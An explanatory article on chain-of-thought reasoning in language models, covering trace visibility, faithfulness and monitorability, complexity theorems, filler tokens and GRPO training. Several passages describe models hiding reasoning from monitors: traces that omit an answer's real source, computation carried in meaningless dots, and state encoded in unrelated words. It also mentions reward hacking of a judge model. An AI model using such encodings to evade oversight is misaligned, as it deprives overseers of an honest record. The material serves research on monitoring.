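# Test-time reasoning in large language models and how far long chains of thought can be trusted

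## What is test-time reasoning, and how much of it can people see?

In test-time reasoning, a large language model writes out intermediate work before it answers a question. This text, which the model writes for itself, is called its chain of thought, or CoT. A reasoning model is a language model trained, mostly by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before it answers. "Test time" is machine-learning jargon for when a model is being used rather than trained, and test-time compute is the computation the model uses while it answers. In *Thinking*, a guide for programmers, Anthropic credits the extra text with better results in mathematics, coding, analysis and long-running computer tasks.

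The text also looks like a record of how the model reached its answer. Developers and safety researchers would like to use it to find out whether a model cheated on a task or worked towards something its users did not want.

### One token at a time

A language model reads and writes tokens, pieces of text about the size of a word or part of a word. To produce the next token, it passes all the text so far through a stack of layers, each of which transforms the numbers from the layer below. The top layer yields a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary. The software draws a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. In symbols, the next token is drawn from p(x<sub>t+1</sub> | x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>t</sub>). An answer after a chain of thought can therefore depend on every token in that chain as well as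 on the question.

Within a single run of the model, results move only upwards through a fixed number of layers. Work on a later token can draw on what the lower layers computed for earlier tokens, but a result from the upper layers can return to the bottom only through this loop, when the model writes it down as a token and then reads it. For this reason, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, describes the chain of thought as a form of working memory. The paper is describing the Transformer, the design behind nearly all frontier models. Some experimental designs with recurrent depth instead pass internal states through the same layers several times before they write anything.

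The "thinking" that a product puts behind a grey panel is made of ordinary tokens, generated by the same process as the reply beneath it. The programmer Armin Ronacher illustrates this with gpt-oss, a model whose weights OpenAI has published. The model writes a marker that opens its working, then ordinary text, then another marker that opens the answer, and a small program sends the two parts to different places.

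A developer can use test-time compute sequentially or in parallel. In the sequential approach, the model writes one long chain, in which each step can build on earlier steps or correct mistakes in them. In the parallel approach, the model generates many separate answers to the same question, and one is chosen by majority vote or with a program that checks each answer. Ten thousand tokens are enough for one chain of that length or ten attempts of a thousand tokens each. The ten attempts cannot build on each other, so the benefit comes entirely from choosing among them. "Thinking longer" usually refers to the sequential approach. Each chain of thought is sequential, even when a system runs several in parallel.

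### From scratchpads to frontier models

In 2021, researchers at Google trained a model to write the intermediate results of tasks such as long addition in what they called a scratchpad, and its accuracy rose. In 2022, another Google group found that large models would work step by step without special training if the prompt included a few worked examples. The group named this chain-of-thought prompting. Later that year, Kojima and colleagues got a similar effect with little more than the sentence "Let's think step by step".

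The reasoning in those experiments was part of the model's ordinary output. Korbak and colleagues point out that the pressures that make a model's output look helpful and harmless therefore also affect this reasoning, which limits how far a reader can trust it. Developers of reasoning models instead reward them mainly for the final result, using reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Training changes the chain of thought only in ways that help the model reach that result. The chain may therefore contain things that training has taught the model to keep out of its answers, including an intention to misbehave.

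OpenAI released the first prominent model of this kind, o1-preview, in September 2024. In *An Alien Mind*, the company's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes that the first results that gave it confidence in the approach came in mid-2023, from an internal project called RLSlow. If his recollection three years later is right, OpenAI had confidence in the approach more than a year before the public saw it. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of a comparable model, DeepSeek-R1, and described how it had trained it. This let anyone with enough hardware run a strong reasoning model and read everything it wrote.

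By late 2026, reasoning has become the normal mode of the strongest models, and customers cannot turn it off on some of them. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* states that both models reject any request to switch reasoning off. In Anthropic's testing, Fable 5.2 kept reasoning at medium effort and above even when the prompt asked for a direct answer. The model still decides how much reasoning to write, and it may skip it on a simple request.

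### Raw traces, summaries and empty fields

How much of a model's reasoning outsiders can read depends on who made the model. The raw trace is the chain of thought as the model wrote it, and a summary is a shortened version that many products show instead. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, Google's *Gemini thinking* and Google Cloud's *Thinking* are the counterparts to Anthropic's guide. The table shows what programmers receive through the API, the interface other software uses to call the model.

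| Developer, and date of its guide | What the API returns by default | What it returns on request | Can the customer switch reasoning off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, November 2026 | The answer and an empty field, on its newer models | A summary | Not on Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 or Opus 5.5; yes on the smaller Haiku 5.5, except at the two highest effort levels |
| OpenAI, June 2026 | The answer | A summary | Yes on GPT-5.5, which has an effort setting of "none" |
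| Google, June 2026, and Google Cloud, August 2026 | The answer | A summary | Not on Gemini 3 Pro or Gemini 3.1 Pro |

None of the three returns the raw trace. OpenAI's guide predates its current flagship, GPT-6 Astra, but according to Vercel's *AI Gateway OpenAI Reasoning*, last updated in September 2026, customers who use OpenAI's models through Vercel still get summaries. The wording in such guides can mislead. For example, Google Cloud's guide invites Agent Studio users to view the "full thinking process", but later explains that the panel shows a summarised version.

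Customers do learn how long the chain was, because they pay for it. OpenAI says a chain usually runs from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, and in its sample bill, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens are reasoning. All three companies can also send back an encrypted copy of the reasoning, which the customer's software returns with the next message so that the model can continue. The customer's own computer may therefore hold the full record in a form that only the developer can read.

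At Anthropic, one model does the reasoning and a different model writes the summary that people see. The reasoning model never sees that summary. Anthropic says the summary preserves the key ideas, but outsiders cannot check this without the raw trace. This matters most for details a safety researcher would look for, such as a passing remark in forty pages of algebra.

Models with published weights are the exception, because whoever runs one generates the tokens and can read them all. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how people who host the company's open model can pass the raw trace on to their users, and adds that OpenAI's own hosted models will not offer this for now. According to the blogger Sean Goedecke, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen models also return the chain word for word through their APIs. He makes the same claim about Claude, but Anthropic's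 current guide contradicts it, so other parts of his list may also be out of date. Independent researchers can therefore study raw reasoning freely in open models, but for the most capable closed models they depend on summaries or on what the developers choose to report.

Developers have given different reasons for withholding the text. When o1 came out, the programmer Simon Willison complained in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models* about paying for tokens he could not see. He quoted OpenAI's explanation that it might one day want to monitor the chain for signs that the model was manipulating its user, and that it had also considered its competitive advantage. In a later guide, *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, OpenAI cites only safety. Pachocki now gives the fullest explanation. He writes that OpenAI hid the chain to protect it from "supervision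 pressure in the long term". The worry is that a company that shows the text to millions of people will soon want it to look presentable and will train the model accordingly, so the chain will reveal less. A lesser motive, he writes, was to prevent distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the text. Anthropic cites "preventing misuse" in its guide, and may refuse requests that try to get the model to include its reasoning in the answer. Google gives no reason in its guide.

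The argument from pressure has support beyond OpenAI, though largely from people with similar interests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, declines to recommend public disclosure in its *Issue Brief* (2026), so that nobody feels obliged to sanitise the text for the public. Korbak and colleagues weigh the same danger against the chance that users would spot and report problems, and make no recommendation either way. The argument is plausible, but the product looks the same whether a company hides the text to protect monitoring or for commercial reasons, so an outsider cannot tell which motive weighs more. The argument also has much less force against showing raw traces to a few auditors in confidence than against showing them to the public.

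### Four things a trace can get right

When a trace is available, people who call it "good reasoning" may mean any of four things, which a small example can distinguish. A user asks a model when a train will arrive if it leaves at 9:40 and the journey takes 85 minutes. Good working converts 85 minutes to 1 hour 25 minutes, adds the hour to get 10:40, then adds the 25 minutes to get 11:05. Suppose the user has also mentioned a colleague's answer in passing, and someone wants to know whether the model worked out the sum or copied the colleague.

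An answer is correct if it matches the facts. A chain of thought is sound if each written step follows from what came before and supports the answer. It is faithful if it reports what actually determined the answer. A monitor is a reader or second model that tries to detect a given property of the model's behaviour, here copying, from what it can observe. Monitorability is how well a monitor can do this.

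A model's written reasoning can omit the source of a correct answer. For example, a model might be asked what time it will be 85 minutes after 9:40, and told that a colleague says 11:05. The model copies the colleague's answer, which is correct, but writes that 85 minutes is 1 hour 15 minutes and that 9:40 plus 1 hour 15 minutes is 11:05. Both statements are false, and the errors cancel. The written reasoning never mentions the colleague, so a monitor checking for copying couldn't tell whether the model copied the answer or was careless with the arithmetic.

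In another case, the model again copies 11:05 but writes out the textbook working. The steps are valid, but the answer is wrong because the user took the departure time from an old timetable and the train actually leaves at 9:50. The account is still unfaithful because the working played no part in producing the answer, and its neatness makes this even harder for the monitor to detect.

An account can be faithful without being sound or visible to the customer. Suppose the colleague says 10:55 and the model ignores him. It mistakes 85 minutes for 1 hour 15, adds that to 9:40, gets 10:55 and writes down exactly what it did. The step and the answer are both wrong, but the text accurately reports the error that led to the answer. If the customer's software receives an empty field instead of that text, the customer still can't tell whether the model made a mistake or copied the colleague's answer.

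In the last case, the colleague says 11:15 and the model adopts that answer. It writes that the colleague has 11:15, that it will check this, that 85 minutes is 1 hour 35 minutes, and that the sum is therefore 11:15. The conversion and the answer are both wrong, and the model didn't really check anything, because it changed the arithmetic to match the colleague's answer. A monitor would still very likely catch the copying, since the text mentions the colleague and then contains an error of exactly the size needed to agree with him.

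The four properties often occur together in practice. The Frontier Model Forum judges that the written reasoning of current frontier models is often meaningfully correlated with their internal processes, though it grants that this is not guaranteed. But each property requires different evidence. A reader can check correctness against an answer key and judge soundness by reading the reasoning carefully. Faithfulness concerns what caused the answer, so reading alone cannot establish it. An experimenter has to change something, such as the colleague's figure, and see whether the answer changes too. Monitorability is a rate measured over many cases, for a particular monitor looking for a particular behavior. A developer's employee with the raw trace and a customer with a three-line summary may have very different chances of detecting the same behavior in the same model.

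## Why does writing out intermediate steps let a model solve harder problems?

A Transformer passes every token through the same number of layers, however hard the question is. Some problems require a series of operations that each depend on the previous result, and the series gets longer as the problem gets larger. Once it is too long for the layers to complete, the model can't solve the problem if it has to answer immediately. Writing out an intermediate result lets the model use all its layers again for the next operation.

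This limit applies to operations done in sequence, so a model can reach it even while doing an enormous amount of work in parallel. Within a layer, the model processes every position in the text at the same time. Attention, which lets each position draw on earlier ones, can gather information from thousands of tokens at once. This design suits a task like counting how often a word occurs on a page, because the model can check all the positions together and then add up the matches. It is poorly suited to a treasure hunt in which each clue gives the location of the next, because the clues have to be followed in order.

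In a model with L layers, information passes through at most L layers on its way to the next token. By the end of a chain of T written tokens, it may have passed through about L × T layers. In a 50-layer model that writes 200 tokens, information can therefore pass through about 10,000 layers. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) call this the model's "effective depth" in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*.

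### Shuffling five objects

Five objects, A to E, stand in a row, and the task is to read a long list of instructions for rearranging them and give the final order. The instruction 2 3 1 5 4, for example, moves the second object to first place, the third to second, the first to third, the fifth to fourth and the fourth to fifth. Mathematicians call each instruction a permutation and the combined effect of several their composition.

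| Instruction | Row afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| 2 3 1 5 4 | B C A E D |
| 5 1 2 3 4 | D B C A E |
| 1 4 3 2 5 | D A C B E |

When a model writes out the row after each instruction, each new row depends only on the previous row and one instruction, so a thousand instructions take a thousand small steps of equal difficulty.

Now suppose the model must give the final row as soon as it has read the list. It can save time by merging neighbouring instructions before it knows what they will act on. The first two instructions in the table have the same effect as the single instruction 4 2 3 1 5. A few layers could merge all the neighbouring pairs at once, and the next few layers could merge the results. Eight instructions take three rounds of merging, a thousand take ten and a million take twenty. The number of rounds grows slowly, as the logarithm of the list's length, but the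 number of layers is fixed, so a long enough list needs more rounds than the layers can carry out.

Every known method needs more rounds as the list gets longer, unless the network also becomes impractically wide. Most complexity theorists believe no method can avoid this, but nobody has proved it. The problem is hard because order matters. A model can add a list of numbers in any order, but swapping two shuffles usually changes the final row. Five is the smallest number of objects for which the problem is this hard. With four or fewer, the shuffles break down into simpler operations that a fixed number of rounds can handle.

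### The theorems

Theorists make the argument exact by comparing a Transformer with a circuit, a network of simple logical gates. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from input to output. Theorists sort problems into classes by how the resources needed to solve them grow with the input length n. "Polynomial" means growing no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³.

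| Class | What suffices to solve the problems in it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AC<sup>0</sup> | Circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size, with AND, OR and NOT gates that take any number of inputs | Checking whether a string contains a 1 |
| TC<sup>0</sup> | The same, plus MAJORITY gates, which output 1 if more than half their inputs are 1 | Deciding whether the number of 1s is odd |
| NC<sup>1</sup> | Polynomial size and two inputs per gate, with depth that grows as log n | Composing permutations of five objects |
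| L | A computer with working memory that grows only as log n | Everything in NC<sup>1</sup> |
| P | A computer with polynomial running time | Solving systems of linear equations |
| P/poly | Circuits of polynomial size and any depth, with a separate circuit for each input length | Everything in P |

Each class contains the one above it. Mathematicians have proved that TC<sup>0</sup> is larger than AC<sup>0</sup>, but they don't know whether NC<sup>1</sup> is larger than TC<sup>0</sup>. David Barrington proved in 1986 that composing permutations of five objects is as hard as any problem in NC<sup>1</sup>. If a fixed-depth, polynomial-size TC<sup>0</sup> circuit could do this task, such circuits could solve every problem in NC<sup>1</sup>, and the two classes would be the same.

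Earlier work had placed Transformers that answer immediately inside TC<sup>0</sup>. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, asked what they gain from t(n) intermediate tokens. Writing CoT(t(n)) for the problems that some Transformer can solve with that many, they proved:

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n)

The left-hand side means that t(n) tokens are enough for anything a Turing machine can do in t(n) steps. A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer, and it reads and writes symbols one at a time on tapes. In the proof, the Transformer writes one token per machine step, recording the machine's new state, what it wrote and which way it moved. The Transformer uses attention to look up what the machine last wrote at its current place on the tape. The right-hand side sets an upper limit on what the Transformer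 can do, because a computer with memory of about t(n) + log n can reproduce it. A second upper limit puts the time such a computer needs at no more than roughly t(n)² + n².

The gain therefore depends on the length of the chain. If the chain grows only with the logarithm of the input length, the model stays within L, and Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem that such a short chain would help solve. A linear chain, whose number of tokens is proportional to the input length, is enough to track any process with a fixed number of states, such as the five-object row with its 120 states. With chains of polynomial length, Transformers can solve exactly the problems in P.

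These results assume an idealised network whose internal numbers have about log(n + t(n)) bits of precision. The lower bound also assumes that each attention head gives equal weight to some positions and none to the rest, that each position can attend only to earlier tokens, and that the network uses a slightly generalised form of the usual normalisation step. The upper bounds do not depend on these three assumptions.

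Feng and colleagues studied two tasks from school mathematics, evaluating arithmetic expressions and solving systems of linear equations, both with whole numbers modulo a prime to avoid rounding. They proved that if TC<sup>0</sup> ≠ NC<sup>1</sup>, then for any depth L and any polynomial Q, there is a length n at which no Transformer of depth L, width at most Q(n) and precision of about log n bits can directly evaluate every arithmetic expression of that length. The same holds for systems of linear equations. With written working, five layers are enough for arithmetic and four for the equations, and the Transformer doesn't have to get wider as the problems get longer. They extended this second result to a broad family of problems in dynamic programming, where the solver builds an answer from the stored answers to smaller subproblems.

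Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, worked with circuits directly. For any polynomial T(n), they proved:

SIZE[T(n)] ⊆ CoT[T(n), log n, 1]

A Transformer of fixed depth can solve any problem that circuits with about T(n) gates can solve, if it writes about T(n) tokens and uses internal vectors of about log n entries and numbers of fixed precision. In the proof, the model writes one token for each gate, looking up the values of the gate's two inputs and computing its output. Li and colleagues describe writing the output down as resetting the depth of the result to zero. With polynomially many tokens, this covers all of P/poly. That is more than Merrill and Sabharwal's P, because Li and colleagues allow a different network for each input length and store the circuit's wiring in it.

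Without a chain of thought, a Transformer of fixed depth and precision can solve only problems in AC<sup>0</sup>, so it cannot tell whether a long enough string of bits has an odd or even number of 1s. A chain of about log n tokens, where n is the input length, doesn't extend it beyond AC<sup>0</sup>. Ten tokens with two possible values each allow only 1,024 different chains, and a shallow circuit can check them all in parallel and pick the consistent one. A longer chain, with as many tokens as the input list has items, is enough to compose a list of permutations of five objects. No Transformer of fixed depth can do this without a chain if TC<sup>0</sup> ≠ NC<sup>1</sup> and its numbers have about log n bits in a simple fixed-point format.

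### What trained models do

The positive theorems prove that suitable weights exist. A mathematician chooses those weights by hand, and training may never find them, as Merrill and Sabharwal point out. The upper limits hold however a model is trained, because training cannot teach a network something that no network of its kind can represent.

Small models trained from scratch learn to use intermediate steps. Feng and colleagues trained Transformers on arithmetic, linear equations and two dynamic programming tasks. Three-layer models trained on worked solutions were nearly perfect on all four tasks, while models with three to five layers that had to answer directly mostly scored below 60%. In the hardest equation task, a correct solution was about 500 tokens long.

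Li and colleagues trained models on the five-object task, asking for one position in the final row. Models that wrote out the steps succeeded, while those that didn't were right about 20% of the time, no better than guessing. Every written row is also another example to learn from, so the researchers tested whether richer training data could explain the difference. They trained other models to predict the same intermediate rows while reading the list. These models got the extra information but couldn't use their predictions as input, and they still mostly scored around 20%.

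Without written steps, models trained on ordinary text fail on much shorter problems than the theory requires. Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, gave open models of up to 14 billion parameters a simpler version of the task, with four letters in four boxes and a list of swaps. Alibaba's Qwen3-14B scored close to 100% on lists of up to 24 swaps when it wrote the arrangement after each swap. Without written steps, it scored 58% on two swaps, and the models capable of the task averaged about 4% on four or more, which is roughly chance (1 in 24).

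The depth theorems can't explain that failure. Four swaps need only two rounds of merging, these models have dozens of layers, and the hardness proof doesn't apply with four objects. The models had evidently not learned the merging method in training. In practice, models need to write steps down well before problems reach the mathematical limit, and how early depends on the model. Later models could solve longer problems without written steps, and this wouldn't contradict any theorem. The theorems guarantee only that, if the conjecture TC<sup>0</sup> ≠ NC<sup>1</sup> is true, there are problems on which any fixed stack of layers fails beyond some length.

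### Thinking in dots

Extra tokens might also help simply because each one lets the model do more computation, whatever the token is. Researchers test this by replacing the chain of thought with filler, such as a row of dots.

In theory, filler tokens such as dots should help only in a limited way. A hundred dots give the model a hundred more positions where it can compute in parallel. But the next token is a dot whatever the model has computed, so the dots can't carry a result from the top layer back to the bottom. Filler therefore makes the computation wider but not deeper, and a model with polynomially many dots remains inside TC<sup>0</sup>.

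In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) looked for a task where the extra width would matter, after earlier tests had found that filler did not improve the performance of Claude 2 or GPT-3.5 on standard benchmarks. Their main task, 3SUM, gives the model a list of digit strings and asks whether any three add up to zero in every position, when each position is added separately and only the last digit of the sum is kept. For example, 10, 73 and 27 qualify, since 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both end in zero. There are many combinations to check, but each can be checked independently, so the model can use each dot to compute the sum of one pair and then, in the next layer, look for a third string that brings the total to zero.

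A four-layer model with 34 million parameters solved every test case with lists of 12 when given filler dots. Without them it scored 66%, close to guessing, despite training for five times as many passes over the data. On a second task, matching pairs in disguised input, the best run scored 93.6% with filler, 95.1% with a real chain of thought and 78.7% with neither.

The models did not learn this easily. When Pfau and colleagues trained them on dots alone, accuracy on lists of 14 stayed at about 71%, no better than when the models answered directly. The models needed examples with written working that split the problem into independent pieces. Examples in which each step depended on the last, as in most human reasoning, did not help them use dots. The researchers concluded that the language models of the day were unlikely to benefit from dots, but that the architecture did not rule it out.

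Some frontier models now benefit from filler tokens, apparently without special training. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, cite tests by Ryan Greenblatt in which 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34% on questions that chain three facts together. In their own tests of the open model DeepSeek V3, filler raised accuracy from 31% to 61% on short systems of equations, from 54% to 72% on adding a number to a remembered fact, and only from 21% to 24% on adding two remembered facts. Filler placed before the question did not help, which makes sense because a token can draw only on what precedes it.

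The researchers also examined the model's internal states. On the equations, the intermediate values appeared across the dots in the same order of layers as when the model answered directly, as if the model had spread a single pass over more positions. With a written chain of thought, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. The theory predicts this difference between width and depth. The hidden values also affected the answer. When the researchers copied the internal states at 100 dots from one fact-plus-number question into another, the model gave the first question's answer 13% of the time.

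*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 13 frontier models on three artificial tasks and found gains of up to 13 percentage points from filler tokens. The gains varied with the model, the task and even the choice of filler. When Qwen3-235B had to count the variables in a piece of code, a list of animals helped it more than Fibonacci numbers did. Filler never matched an ordinary chain of thought. In one multiplication test on Qwen3-235B, the gain remained when the researchers prevented the filler tokens from drawing on the question. Those tokens cannot have been working on the problem, so they must have helped in some other way. An improvement from filler is therefore weak evidence of hidden reasoning unless someone also examines the model's internal computation.

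Outside artificial tasks, the evidence that filler tokens help is mixed. *Think Fast* (2026) reports almost no effect from filler on a range of benchmarks, though repeating the question helped GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Opus models moderately. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports gains of up to 12 points on multiple-choice questions in smaller open models, and much smaller gains in more capable ones. Multiple-choice questions about general knowledge rarely need many dependent steps, so those gains may have little to do with reasoning. The evidence best supports the view that current models can do some parallel work over meaningless tokens, but that this rarely helps much on ordinary questions.

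*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) shows a sharper difference between dots and written steps, but for a more restricted kind of network in which each attention head reads from a single position. To decide whether a string contains an odd number of 1s, such a network needs a written chain about as long as the string. If it can write only dots, it needs a number of them that grows faster than any polynomial in the string's length. Real models use a more flexible form of attention, and Li and colleagues found that a single layer is enough for them to learn this task, so the gap doesn't carry over directly.

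### Words that carry information

When a model can't solve a problem in a single pass, its intermediate results have to go through the tokens it writes. Some safety researchers base part of their hopes for oversight on this. But the chains in the proofs all work, and not all of them are readable. Feng and colleagues' network writes equations that a person could check, Merrill and Sabharwal's writes codes for the moves of a Turing machine, and Li and colleagues' writes the outputs of logic gates as a string of zeros and ones.

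The five-object task has 120 possible rows, so a model could use a different English word for each. It might write "plum" for D A C B E and "harbour" for the row after that, and still reach the right answer every time. The words could even form a plausible story about something else. The method works as long as the model can recover the row at the next step from what it wrote. Models usually write readable steps because they learned from text that people wrote for each other, but later training can change this.

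## How do models learn to reason at length, and what does the extra length buy?

The theorems take a model's weights as given, but developers have to find those weights by training, and for reasoning models they rely mainly on trial and error. They give a model thousands of questions whose answers a program can check, have it attempt each one several times, and adjust its weights to make the successful attempts more likely. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. In the purest form of RLVR, developers give the model no examples of good reasoning and reward it only for its final answer.

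### Four attempts at one question

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes DeepSeek's version of the method. The training questions included about 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 in competitive programming, 22,000 in science and 15,000 in logic. A program compares the model's final answer with the known one, or runs the model's code against test cases, and returns a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine. It also avoided using a neural network to judge answers to these questions, because a model in a long training run tends to find and exploit the judge's weaknesses, a problem known as reward hacking.

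To turn rewards into changes in the weights, DeepSeek used Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which its researchers had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO compares attempts at the same question with one another. If a group of G attempts earns rewards r<sub>1</sub> to r<sub>G</sub>, the "advantage" of attempt i is:

A<sub>i</sub> = (r<sub>i</sub> − mean(r<sub>1</sub>, …, r<sub>G</sub>)) / std(r<sub>1</sub>, …, r<sub>G</sub>)

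Suppose the question is again when a train arrives if it leaves at 9:40 and takes 85 minutes, and the model makes four attempts.

| Attempt | Final answer | Reward | Advantage | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11:05 | 1 | +1 | 100 |
| 2 | 11:05 | 1 | +1 | 400 |
| 3 | 10:55 | 0 | −1 | 100 |
| 4 | 11:15 | 0 | −1 | 400 |

The mean reward is 0.5 and so is the standard deviation, which gives each success an advantage of +1 and each failure −1. If only the first attempt had succeeded, its advantage would have been +1.73 and that of each failure −0.58, so a success gets a larger advantage when it is rarer. If all four attempts succeed or all four fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group, so the useful questions are those it gets right only some of the time. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses a variant called DAPO that discards groups in which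 every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails.

Training then changes the weights θ to increase this quantity, averaged over questions and groups of attempts:

J(θ) = E[ (1/G) Σ<sub>i</sub> ( min(ρ<sub>i</sub>A<sub>i</sub>, clip(ρ<sub>i</sub>, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A<sub>i</sub>) − β D<sub>KL</sub>(π<sub>θ</sub> ‖ π<sub>ref</sub>) ) ]

The ratio ρ<sub>i</sub> is the probability that the current weights give to attempt i, divided by its probability when the model produced it. J grows when attempts with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage become less likely. Clipping limits how much J can gain from these changes in one round. With ε = 0.2, for example, raising a successful attempt's probability by more than 20% does not increase J further. The last term, weighted by β, penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model.

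GRPO assigns the same advantage to every token in an attempt. If the model reaches 11:05 through two arithmetic errors that cancel, GRPO reinforces both errors as strongly as it would reinforce correct steps.

The older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), usually trains a second network to predict, at each token, how well the attempt will turn out. DeepSeek argues that this is especially hard with long chains, because the model may later reverse what it has written so far. The second network is also about as large as the model itself. GRPO replaces it with the group's average score but needs more attempts per question, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). In DeepSeek's own comparison on mathematics problems, a carefully tuned PPO came close to GRPO, so GRPO's main benefit is that it needs fewer computing resources and less tuning.

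### What happened to R1-Zero

DeepSeek tested the pure form of RLVR by training DeepSeek-R1-Zero from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had learned only to predict text. The prompt asked for reasoning and then an answer, each between its own markers. The model received one reward for a correct answer and another, weighted equally, for using the markers. At each training step, it made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 steps.

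During training, the accuracy of DeepSeek's model on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average for human competitors. Its responses to the training questions grew longer throughout, and it began spending hundreds to thousands of tokens checking its work and trying other approaches. At one stage it suddenly used the word "wait" more often, which DeepSeek called an "aha moment". DeepSeek attributed the growth in length solely to the model's own adaptation.

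The engineers also influenced the length somewhat. They capped each attempt at 32,768 tokens until step 8,200 and then doubled the cap, at which point both length and accuracy jumped. Some attempts had evidently been hitting the old cap. The jump in accuracy is good evidence that extra length can help, but part of the well-known curve reflects the change in the cap.

DeepSeek trained R1, the model it offered to the public, from the same base model as R1-Zero. It first fine-tuned the base model on thousands of examples of R1-Zero's reasoning that people and another model had edited for readability. R1's first checkpoint scored 59.0% on AIME 2024. Reinforcement learning and more fine-tuning raised this to 79.8%, about two points above R1-Zero, which was trained without any edited examples.

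### A formula that favours long wrong answers

Many programs for GRPO apply the objective to each token and then average over the tokens in an attempt. In this form, which *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (2026) writes out, the sum over attempts becomes:

(1/G) Σ<sub>i</sub> (1/|o<sub>i</sub>|) Σ<sub>t</sub> min(ρ<sub>i,t</sub>A<sub>i</sub>, clip(ρ<sub>i,t</sub>, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A<sub>i</sub>)

Here |o<sub>i</sub>| is the number of tokens in attempt i. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, showed that dividing by this number teaches a model to write shorter answers when it is right and longer ones when it is wrong. In the train example, each token of the short correct attempt gets a push of +0.01, and each token of the long correct one gets only +0.0025. For the wrong attempts, the pushes are −0.01 per token for the short one and −0.0025 for the long one, so a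 longer wrong attempt gets a smaller penalty per token.

Liu and colleagues found the same division in all five open-source PPO implementations they examined, although it does not appear in PPO's formula. Other groups had used some of these implementations to reproduce R1-Zero's growth in length, so those groups' results offer less independent confirmation than they seemed to.

The researchers' corrected version, Dr. GRPO, drops the division by length and the division by the standard deviation, the second of which gives extra weight to questions that are nearly always right or nearly always wrong. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, with each version. Length rose along with reward under both, but only ordinary GRPO kept increasing it after the reward had begun to level off. Dr. GRPO also made wrong answers on the test problems much shorter without lowering accuracy.

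Later papers find the same direction of bias but differ on its size. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports that a model trained on both correct and incorrect answers wrote more than one trained on correct answers alone. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that the effect is not very significant in GRPO, because successes and failures roughly balance. It reports a stronger effect in GSPO, a related method that computes one probability ratio for a whole response.

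It is also unclear how much of this applies to R1-Zero. Liu and colleagues attribute the division by length to GRPO as DeepSeek first published it, but the formula in *DeepSeek-R1* treats each attempt as a whole, without that division. The most reasonable reading is that some of the growth was real, since length rose even under the corrected formula, and that an unknown part was a by-product of the software. Growth in chain length during training is therefore poor evidence on its own that a model is learning to reason better.

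Signs of the "aha moment" also appeared before any reinforcement learning. When Liu and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3-Base 500 mathematics questions, it wrote things like "wait" and "aha". R1-Zero did so more often, but its answers weren't necessarily more accurate when it did. DeepSeek acknowledges that the web pages used to train the base model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have picked up some of these habits from them.

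### New ability or better odds?

R1-Zero's accuracy on single attempts rose fivefold. The model might have learned to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or it might have become more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to distinguish these possibilities using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts.

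Suppose a test has two problems, and training raises a model's success rate on the first from 30% to 80% but lowers it on the second from 1% to zero. Its average score on a single attempt rises from 15.5% to 40%. But its pass@256, the average chance of solving each problem at least once in 256 attempts, falls from about 96% to 50%, because the untrained model had a 92% chance of solving the second problem at least once and the trained model never solves it. Training has made the model more useful to anyone who asks only once, but it can now solve fewer problems.

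Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. Models trained with RLVR scored higher at k = 1, but their base models overtook them as k grew to the tens or hundreds. On one set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about nine points higher than its trained counterpart at k = 128. In a separate run, single-attempt accuracy rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while pass@256 steadily fell.

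Lucky guesses could inflate the base model's score, since a wrong chain sometimes ends in the right number. The researchers therefore read the chains for the hardest school-level problems each model had solved. The base model had at least one valid chain for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Guessing is even less plausible in programming, where code has to pass every test.

They went further and argued that all the trained model's reasoning was already present in the base model. The evidence for this is weaker. On AIME 2024, the base model could solve nearly every problem the trained model could, which fits the claim. But the test of whether the base model would have written the same chains used only two problems, with 16 responses from each model.

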